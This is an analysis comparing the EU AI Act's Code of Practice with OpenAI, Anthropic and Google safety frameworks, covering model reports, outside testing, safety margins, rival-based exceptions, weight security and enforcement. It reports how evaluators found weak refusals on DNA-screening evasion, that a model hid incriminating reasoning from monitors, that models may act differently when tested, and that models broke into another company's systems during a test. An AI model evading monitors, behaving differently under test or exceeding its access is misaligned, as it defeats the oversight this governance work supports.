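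Unless its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", a company can go ahead without outside evaluators only if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter most for manipulation, where the science is new and qualified evaluators may be scarce.

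Outside testing continues after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning where available. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

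### What a Model Report must contain

The company presents its evidence in a Model Report. According to Samwald and colleagues, the report must include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outside evaluators or governments;
- the estimates of each risk, and a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully elicited;
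- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with an explanation of how the company ran and scored each test;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any available reports from the outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- the safeguards, their limitations, and a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

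A justification is easier to test later if it states the conditions under which it would fail. A company might write that its biology safeguards are adequate as long as nobody has a reliable way around its filters. If someone then published a reliable workaround, the company would find it hard to claim that nothing important had changed.

Random samples make it harder for the company to show only its best examples. They also let the AI Office see whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because of a software fault. However, five samples reveal little about rare behaviour. If 2% of a model's answers were dangerous, five random answers would have about a 90% chance of including none of them (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

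The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the company may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, the company must provide an interim report without delay, with its justification for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. With this extension, the full report for a model released on 17 November 2026 would be due by 8 December, so customers could use the model for three weeks before the AI Office received the test results.

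### Keeping the report up to date

A company must update the Model Report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. For its most capable models on the market, it must also provide an update at least every six months, unless:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed since the last report;
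- the company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a looser version of this rule. OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and does not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The public text leaves out propensities and affordances, so OpenAI's exception might apply to a model that learned no new skills but became more inclined to deceive its users, even though the Code's first exception would not.

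The six-month deadline may rarely matter for a company that releases models quickly. OpenAI publishes a system card, a document on a model's tests and safeguards, with each major release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, 56 days later, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, 75 days after that. At that pace, a model may no longer be among the company's most capable when its first six-month update is due. Updates after incidents or new discoveries would then be more important than the regular ones.

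### How the three companies decide

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Proxy tests, then expert testing and other evidence | Whatever evidence supports the argument in a Risk Report | "Early warning evaluations", plus a safety case once a model reaches a CCL |
| Timing | Before deployment | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | Before a new model's first external release, with limited exceptions |
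| Outside parties | May give input | Must review a report if it meets two conditions | Involved "as needed" |

OpenAI's automated tests measure danger only indirectly. A low score can help rule out a threshold, but a high score does not establish that the model has reached it. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. A model that answers them all might still give poor advice when an experiment goes wrong. OpenAI therefore makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This prevents one misleading test from deciding the matter, but it also means outsiders cannot predict OpenAI's conclusion from the scores alone.

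Much like the Code, OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. OpenAI's public text is weaker on outside testing, since OpenAI says it "may" obtain input from external experts, whereas the Code generally requires independent evaluation.

Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The report sets out how each threat could occur, the evidence about the models, and the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, whereas the Code's test is whether the risk is acceptable.

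Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model, so Risk Reports alone could not replace Model Reports. If it releases a significantly more capable model between Risk Reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

Anthropic must have a Risk Report externally reviewed in two situations. The first is when the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. Anthropic says it is working towards making comprehensive external review a regular practice.

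These reviewers comment on the reasoning in a nearly complete report, whereas the Code's evaluators test the model itself. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. A reviewer might notice that a conclusion does not follow from the evidence but miss a dangerous ability that Anthropic's own tests failed to find. Anthropic also includes evaluations by external parties in its reports "as appropriate", and these could detect abilities that its own tests missed.

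Google identifies risks, assesses the model without safeguards, adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it. In the assessment without safeguards, early warning evaluations measure how close the model is to each capability level. A later version needs a full new assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or material performance gains that Google believes could undermine the earlier case for safety. For automated AI research, Google also uses its own record of progress, because it doubts that anyone else will put significantly more effort into that use of its models.

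Once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. If a model reaches neither a CCL nor a TCL, Google considers its risk acceptable without a safety case. The Code requires a detailed justification in both situations. Wrongly concluding that a model is below a threshold is the more dangerous mistake, yet Google's framework requires a shorter argument for that conclusion.

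### The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI rated its latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It was the first model that OpenAI released externally at the High level for self-improvement. OpenAI lists separate tests for High and Critical in biology, but lists tests only for High in self-improvement.

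The biology rating can be compared with results from an outside evaluator. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation, which specialises in biological risks, gives these results:

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answers to difficult questions about virology and laboratory work | About 61%, against 21.6% for human experts and about 58% for GPT-6 Astra |
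| World-Class Biology | Highly specialised biological knowledge | Lower than GPT-6 Astra |
| ReproBAIT | Ability to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers | 77.9% to 106.6%, above the published baseline in some tasks |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | Ability to get past the screening of DNA orders | 69.8% without safeguards, against 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra |

Some evidence supports the internal validity of the virology result. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times, and the model also scored about 61% on an updated version designed to be harder to pass with shortcuts. If shortcuts had produced the first score, the second should have been lower.

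These results are consistent with a High rating but do not prove it. OpenAI's High threshold concerns whether a novice could create a known threat, and none of these tests had novices work in a laboratory. The results also do not clearly rule out a Critical rating. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves that rating in biology but is "not so confident" about this.

SecureBio also found a weakness in the safeguards. With the separate biology filters turned off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the screening-evasion requests, while previous models had refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards refused throughout, so the filters might have been enough, but the early version would have refused very few requests from an attacker who got past them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. This is a good argument for outside testing before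 release, because OpenAI still had time to fix the problem.

SecureBio had 15 business days between first access on 26 October and its final report on 13 November, and it received the updated launch candidates only on 6 November. The Code's example is 20 business days, but 15 isn't necessarily too short, since the appropriate time depends on the method and how new it is. SecureBio had already used several of the same tests on GPT-6 Astra.

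In a Model Report, OpenAI would have to connect these scores to a risk by estimating how much more likely an attack becomes when a novice can use a model that scores 61% on virology questions. It would also have to explain what would make that estimate wrong, supply random samples from the tests, and compare the risk with and without safeguards. SecureBio tested only for biological misuse, so OpenAI would need other evaluators, or a valid exception, for cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI included alignment evaluations, which are relevant to loss of control, by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

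Anthropic and Google could handle the same results differently. An Anthropic model with only the abilities that OpenAI rates High for self-improvement would fall well short of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. External review of the Risk Report would therefore be optional unless the Trust requested it, even if the public version were heavily redacted. Google would probably respond to the virology scores by looking more closely at the CBRN levels, and would involve outside experts if it thought them necessary. It would have to write a safety case only if it concluded that the model had reached the CCL. In both cases, the Code would require a Model Report and, unless an exception applied, independent testing.

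### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

When OpenAI first flagged Astra as possibly Critical in August 2026, it relied on test results and expert assessments that could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It did not rate the model Critical outright until September.

OpenAI's wording for other models also suggests two kinds of decision. In July, it wrote that it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and biology, while in November it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra "meets" the High threshold for self-improvement. The safeguards may be the same in both cases, but "treating" models as High does not commit OpenAI to the view that they have the dangerous ability.

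This method places the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe. It suits threats that would be slow or dangerous to prove, and it is consistent with the precautionary principle in the Code's recitals. Its downsides fall partly on legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions a filter blocks because of a danger that may not exist.

A precautionary rating is also less informative, because a regulator cannot tell how serious the danger is if "High" can mean either that a model is dangerous or that nobody can show it is safe. As models improve on the tests, companies may become unable to show that any new model is below a threshold. The tier would then no longer distinguish between advanced models.

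The Code requires each model to have at least one tier that it has not reached, but does not explain how to count a tier that the company cannot rule out. In August, OpenAI could not have said with any confidence that its new model had not reached Critical. A cautious company in that position would define another tier.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test becomes saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. A better model than Astra could not score higher on that test. On ExploitGym, a similar test, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, so it could still measure progress.

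A model may also score high on an old test because it encountered the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of ExploitBench using flaws from the previous three months. This makes the results more trustworthy but harder to compare with older ones, unless OpenAI reruns the earlier models on the new version. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other content, because recent models had scored at or near the maximum.

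A saturated test can still help show that a model has not reached a threshold. If a small new model scored 20% on the original ExploitBench after thorough elicitation, a company would have good reason to think it was far behind Astra at this task. For the strongest models, the company needs harder tests or a different kind of evidence. Under the Code, a company may have to update its Model Report if new developments materially undermine the external validity of the tests it used. A model that detects signs of testing may behave differently in real use, which makes a reassuring result less reliable.

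### What outsiders can check

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and must treat it as confidential. As with frameworks, the public may get only a summary, which needs to include only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. The company can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

A system card can omit a probability estimate that the company has given to the AI Office. It can also contain an impressive list of scores from poorly designed tests. Readers can sometimes see mistakes, as when OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. But they cannot tell from the card whether the company's full evidence met the Code's standard.

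Independent evaluators can reveal more. SecureBio published its dates of access, its main results and the problem it had with model refusals, and it assessed its own work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent evaluations. If an evaluator reported that a company had given it two days with a model version that refused most questions, outsiders would have strong evidence of a breach. A favourable report covers only the risks the evaluator tested, so outsiders would still have to rely on the AI Office to check the rest.

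## What must happen once a tier is reached

A company can still release a model that has reached a tier. Under the Code and all three companies' frameworks, such a model needs stronger safeguards, and the company decides whether to release it based on how much risk remains with those safeguards in place. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that it was Critical for cybersecurity. The rules differ on how much remaining risk a company may accept, and on whether it may accept more because its rivals are less careful.

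### When the Code requires a company to stop

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, Samwald and colleagues require it to do three things before it proceeds:

1. limit access as far as necessary, by withholding the model, restricting its licence or permitted uses, or withdrawing or recalling it;
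2. add safeguards;
3. identify and analyse the risks again, and make a new decision.

Suppose a company discovers a month after release that its model can break into hospital networks and that its filters catch only half of the requests to do so. It could restrict hacking tasks to vetted customers the same day, build a better filter over the following weeks, and reopen access once a new assessment shows the risk is acceptable. It would have to withdraw the model only if lesser restrictions were not enough. A company that has published the model's weights has fewer options, because it cannot recall downloaded copies.

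The safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning. The company must also test whether they work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more the company relies on the safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be. For example, the quality of a biology filter hardly matters if the model can't help anyone build a weapon, but if it can, the filter may be the main reason for calling the risk acceptable.

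### The safety margin

Companies must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or the safeguards fail.

Suppose a company's cyber tier starts at 60% success on a hacking test, and its new model scores 45%. With earlier models, better prompting raised the initial scores by up to 20 points. The new model could therefore reach 65%, so the company treats the tier as reached and adds the safeguards now.

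A less cautious company might use the average past improvement instead of the largest. If that average were 8 points, the company would expect a score of 53% and conclude that the model was below the tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no formula, so two companies with the same evidence could make opposite decisions. Each would have to describe its margin in the Model Report, and the AI Office could question it.

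The margin also applies to safeguards. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in tests, but earlier filters with the same score blocked only 95% after a few months of use, the company should plan for 5% of these requests getting through instead of 1%.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced tighter controls for Astra because the company could not rule out the Critical level. This had a similar effect to a safety margin, but OpenAI did not quantify "cannot rule out", so an outsider could not have calculated which score would trigger the controls. The standard also covers only uncertainty about what the model can do, while the Code requires an allowance for the safeguards as well.

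### What each company does at a threshold

| | What the company does | Test for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Adds safeguards before release and security controls during development | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI, Critical | Also adds safeguards during development | The same test, which now applies to development too |
| Google, Critical Capability Level | Adds safeguards and prepares a safety case | Google decides whether to accept the remaining risk |
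| Anthropic, any of its four thresholds | Follows its company plan for that threshold | Benefits justify the remaining risk |
| The Code, any tier | Adds the safeguards in its framework for that tier | Each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a safety margin |

Google's process is closest to the Code's because both end with a decision about the remaining risk. OpenAI's wording seems stricter, but the company still decides what "sufficiently" means.

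OpenAI does not require safeguards against misuse in every High category. For AI self-improvement, its table of thresholds lists only security safeguards, although a separate rule requires a report on misalignment safeguards if the model can also carry out long attacks without human direction. A signatory of the Code would have to show that the whole loss-of-control risk was acceptable, and security against theft would not be enough to show this.

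OpenAI's rule for Critical models comes closest to a ban. The company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Because OpenAI writes that standard, it can end the halt itself. In August it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stronger security requirements. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped everything until it had published a full standard. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and that the controls it announced were the standard for continuing. Both readings are possible because the rule does not specify how detailed a standard must be.

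By 1 September, OpenAI had said that safeguards for this level must stop attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers also check for misuse, and OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

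These figures show a large improvement but do not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the classifiers caught 90% of the requests that Astra failed to refuse, only 0.85% would succeed. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, but a jailbreak that defeats one may also help defeat the other. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes the monitors for misaligned behaviour less reliable.

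OpenAI extended such monitoring to training and testing. According to its August description, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The proposal would bring OpenAI's practice closer to Measure 4.2, which covers development as well as release.

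Anthropic's company plan is more specific for some thresholds than for others. For novel weapons, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and give policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early. For misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, it promises only to describe the models, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. For automated research, the plan includes:

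- logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assessing its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- making its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay people to report weaknesses;
- publishing Risk Reports on this work, with at least one external reviewer.

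### Anthropic's argument about rivals

Up to version 2.2, Anthropic's policy required the company's safeguards to "keep risks below acceptable levels" whatever its rivals did.

Anthropic gave up this standard because it sees a collective action problem, in which a choice that looks responsible for one company could leave everyone worse off. Suppose a careful developer creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and two careless ones create a 5% chance each. If the chances are independent, the total yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 10.7%. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 9.8%. But if the others relied on its safety research and their risks rise to 6% each without it, the pause raises the total to about 11.6%.

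The argument is logically sound, but it depends on how much a pause would affect the other developers. In the example, a rise in their risks from just 5% to about 5.5% each would cancel the benefit of the pause. Nobody can measure this effect reliably, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to overestimate it. Every developer can also see itself as the careful one. If all three reasoned this way, none would pause, even if they all preferred a joint pause.

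Critics such as thezvi have focused on the loss of firm promises. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but it does not show that the new policy will produce safer decisions.

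Anthropic has kept some promises that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which have crossed its threshold for automated AI research:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
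| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, but Anthropic would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

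None of these promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not promise to.

Anthropic must still explain a decision to go ahead. Its Risk Reports must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, even if Anthropic contributes little to the world's total risk. If the risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly by comparison with rivals, it must also describe the competition, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, not only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

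### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower exception in its section on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its requirements for that kind of capability. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

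Suppose 100 people a year want to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success with either OpenAI's model or a rival's. The rival has no safeguards, so all 100 can use its model, and the world can expect one attack a year. If OpenAI weakened its filters and 50 of these people switched to its model, the expected number would still be one. In absolute terms, however, OpenAI's model would now help cause an expected half an attack a year.

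If OpenAI's model were more helpful to attackers and gave each one who used it a 2% chance of success, the expected number of attacks would be 50 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.01 = 1.5 a year. OpenAI's exception would then not apply, because weaker filters would meaningfully increase the risk. The exception is therefore easiest to use when OpenAI's model helps attackers no more than the rival's does.

Applying such a rule repeatedly can also let risk accumulate. If five companies in turn each add 20% to the existing risk, and each considers its own addition too small to matter, the total rises by a factor of 1.2^5, or about 2.5. OpenAI could limit this by measuring every change against a fixed starting point, but then it would no longer be counting only the latest addition.

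### Whether Measure 4.2 leaves room for these arguments

Under the Code, companies choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. But Measure 4.2 concerns the systemic risks "stemming from the model", and the Code interprets risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. An argument about rivals is therefore more likely to fit the Code if it affects the estimate of harm from the company's own model.

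OpenAI's argument may do so, because if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, one more model might cause little additional harm. Samwald and colleagues list market analyses of other models' capabilities among the information companies can gather about a risk. The AI Office also accepts marginal-risk clauses in exceptional circumstances. OpenAI would still have to judge the risk acceptable under the criteria in its legal framework, with a safety margin.

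Anthropic's argument that the world benefits when a careful company stays at the frontier is harder to fit into the Code, because it gives a reason to tolerate the risk of a catastrophe rather than a way to reduce it. Under the Code, benefits matter when companies choose safeguards. For example, it encourages filters that block dangerous biology without blocking useful medicine. It also requires companies to put effort into risk management in proportion to the risk. Neither principle clearly allows a company to accept a higher risk because its model is useful.

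Anthropic could reply that people always consider benefits when deciding which risks are acceptable. For example, they accept risks from surgery that they would not accept from a cosmetic. Since the Code leaves the criteria to companies, Anthropic could try to include benefits in them and justify that choice to the AI Office. This reading is possible but probably not the best, because the Code directs signatories to interpret all its measures in light of the aim to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

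There may be no conflict at present. For non-novel weapons and misaligned systems, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the criteria it recommends to the whole industry. A conflict would arise if Anthropic concluded in a Risk Report that a model posed a high absolute risk but that its benefits justified release. Anthropic would then have to explain in the Model Report why the same risk was acceptable under the Code. If it could not, Measure 4.2 would require it to restrict or withhold the model, even if a careless competitor was about to release a better one.

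### The Code's own relative rule

The Code makes one exception that depends on other developers. It exempts a model from its entire security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model because a more capable one is already freely available.

This exception is much narrower than the companies' clauses. It removes only the duty to protect the model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, so the company must still prevent misuse and judge the remaining risks acceptable. It also applies only if the other developer's model is open-weight, because that developer can't take it back. A rival's closed model does not count, however poor its safeguards. The exception will therefore rarely help the companies with the most capable models.

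Samwald and colleagues do not explain how to compare models with different strengths. Suppose an open-weight model is better than a company's model at programming, mathematics and languages but worse at virology. The open model might be more capable on average, but someone who wanted to make a pathogen would still have a reason to steal the company's model. The Code is meant to reduce systemic risk, so the company should not rely on the average in such a case.

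### How well a company must protect the weights

For models that are not exempt, the Code requires companies to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to stop. These must include hostile outsiders who do not work for a state. The Code defines them as a group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

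This closely matches the attacker that RAND uses for the third of its five security levels. *Safety Security Framework*, a framework outline modelled on the Code, therefore sets level 3 as the minimum. The company must also consider its models' current and expected capabilities, so a more dangerous model may need protection against stronger attackers.

Appendix 4 turns the goal into particular measures. The company must, among other things:

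- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights of unreleased models;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit;
- check at least every six months who and what has permission to access them;
- run background checks on staff who could obtain access;
- keep models in isolated environments so that they cannot copy themselves out;
- test its defences with frequent simulated attacks.

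A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It can also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

The companies' own standards are difficult to compare with this goal:

| Standard | Attackers covered |
|---|---|
| The Code's minimum | The ten-person group, and insiders, including AI models |
| Google's Security Level 2+, for misuse thresholds | Includes added measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals |
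| Anthropic's ASL-3, as revised in May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state |
| RAND level 4, which Anthropic recommends for novel weapons and automated research | Routine operations by the most capable states |

Google's added measures address the same kinds of attacker as the Code, but the "2+" label does not show that they would stop a group with €1 million. OpenAI's posts about Astra describe many similar controls, such as isolating environments and encrypting saved copies of the model, but do not define an attacker by size or budget.

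The clearest difference concerns insiders. The Code's examples include senior managers and senior researchers, whom Anthropic might well class as sophisticated. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people with unguarded access to a model, which a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. These are reasonable grounds for spending more on filters, but a single thief could also give large numbers of people unguarded access by publishing the weights. Anthropic can comply with the Code by protecting against such insiders under its separate compliance framework, whether or not ASL-3 requires it.

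Anthropic's recommendation of roughly RAND level 4 is stronger than the Code's minimum, but Anthropic has not promised to reach that level on its own. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory at level 3 could not proceed if it had concluded that only level 4 would make a model's risk acceptable. Anthropic's own policy could allow the company to proceed if its leaders decided that the benefits justified the risk.

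## Who can enforce the rules, and what happened in 2026

A company's managers and board decide what to do if it breaks its own voluntary framework. The European Commission can demand documents, test the model and impose a fine if the company breaks Article 55. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

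### Enforcement inside the companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports, and in some cases the board does too. Google's framework does not specify who can block a release.

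These people know the models better than a regulator does, and they can act quickly. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra's hacking abilities on the evening of 6 August and announced new restrictions the next day. But they work for the company that wants to sell the model. If OpenAI's leaders rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, nobody outside the company could overrule them under the framework, and the public might never find out.

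The company can also rewrite the rules. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework a "living document" that it expects to keep updating. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, The Next Web describes the delay to Astra as the framework working as intended, but doubts that such delays will survive commercial pressure. It points out that six months earlier Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause.

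### What the Commission can do

Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, matches the Commission's main powers to four articles of the AI Act. The Act attaches conditions to each of them:

| Article | Power | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts, and demand access to it | The company's information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
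| 93 | Require safeguards, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To require safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A provider can be fined just for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

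The power to remove a model from the market is a stronger threat than a fine, because even a large fine might not deter a company in a close race. A company that expected to earn an extra €2 billion by releasing a model two months early could pay a €600 million fine and still be €1.4 billion better off.

The Commission may need months before it can order a recall, because it would normally ask for information first, then evaluate the model, then require safeguards. The Act does not explicitly require an evaluation before a recall, but the Commission would need strong evidence to defend the recall in court. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a company might already have replaced a model by the time the Commission finished investigating it.

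The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice. In these talks, the AI Office and a provider discuss how to improve the provider's practices. The AI Office may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. It had held such talks since August 2025, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could not compel anyone to cooperate during that first year.

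The AI Office is small for this task. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower tool could matter most for unreleased models, since outsiders have little chance of noticing that a company has skipped a safety test on one.

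### What signing the Code changes

When a company signs the Code, the Commission can check it against detailed commitments as well as the general wording of Article 55. Signing can also help the company, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. EUbusiness reports that the AI Office planned to work closely with providers in the first year, especially those that adhered to the Code.

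But signing the Code does not limit any of the Commission's four powers. A signatory that breaks a promise in the Code also does not automatically infringe the Act. If it delivered an incident report two days after the Code's deadline, the Commission could treat the delay as evidence that it failed to report "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires, but would have to establish that breach before fining the company for it.

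### Who must answer for risk inside a company

Under Commitment 8 of the Code, a signatory must decide who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the company. European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) names four responsibilities, which the Code describes roughly as follows:

- Risk oversight: a board committee, for example, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
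- Risk ownership: senior managers, such as the head of research, manage the risks from the models they are responsible for.
- Support and monitoring: an executive such as a chief risk officer helps the risk owners and checks their work. This executive must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance: someone such as a chief auditor tells the board whether the whole arrangement works.

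Suppose a biology test gives an unclear result two days before a planned release. The head of research, who is responsible for the risk, may want to go ahead. The chief risk officer, who has no product to launch, can challenge that decision, and the board committee can ask both to explain. Afterwards, the auditor can check whether anyone ignored the company's procedure.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A chief risk officer who lacks the resources to run a test depends on the researchers' account of the model. According to the Commission's report, the allocation of responsibilities is the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification, and the report provides a checklist for it.

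OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could provide some of the support and monitoring, but only if the executive responsible for that work were independent of research and product development. The public description of the group as "cross-functional" does not show whether that executive is independent. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the EU, and a separate company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for it in California. The Irish company's board can oversee the risks properly only if it learns promptly about experiments run by other parts of OpenAI.

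Commitment 8 does not make any of these people personally liable. If the Commission imposes a fine under Article 101, the provider pays.

### How quickly a company must report an incident

Article 55 gives no number of days for reporting a serious incident. Samwald and colleagues set four deadlines in the Code, which run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
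|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape or theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report even if it only has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The deadline for reporting a cyberattack is shorter than for a death, probably because an attack may still be spreading.

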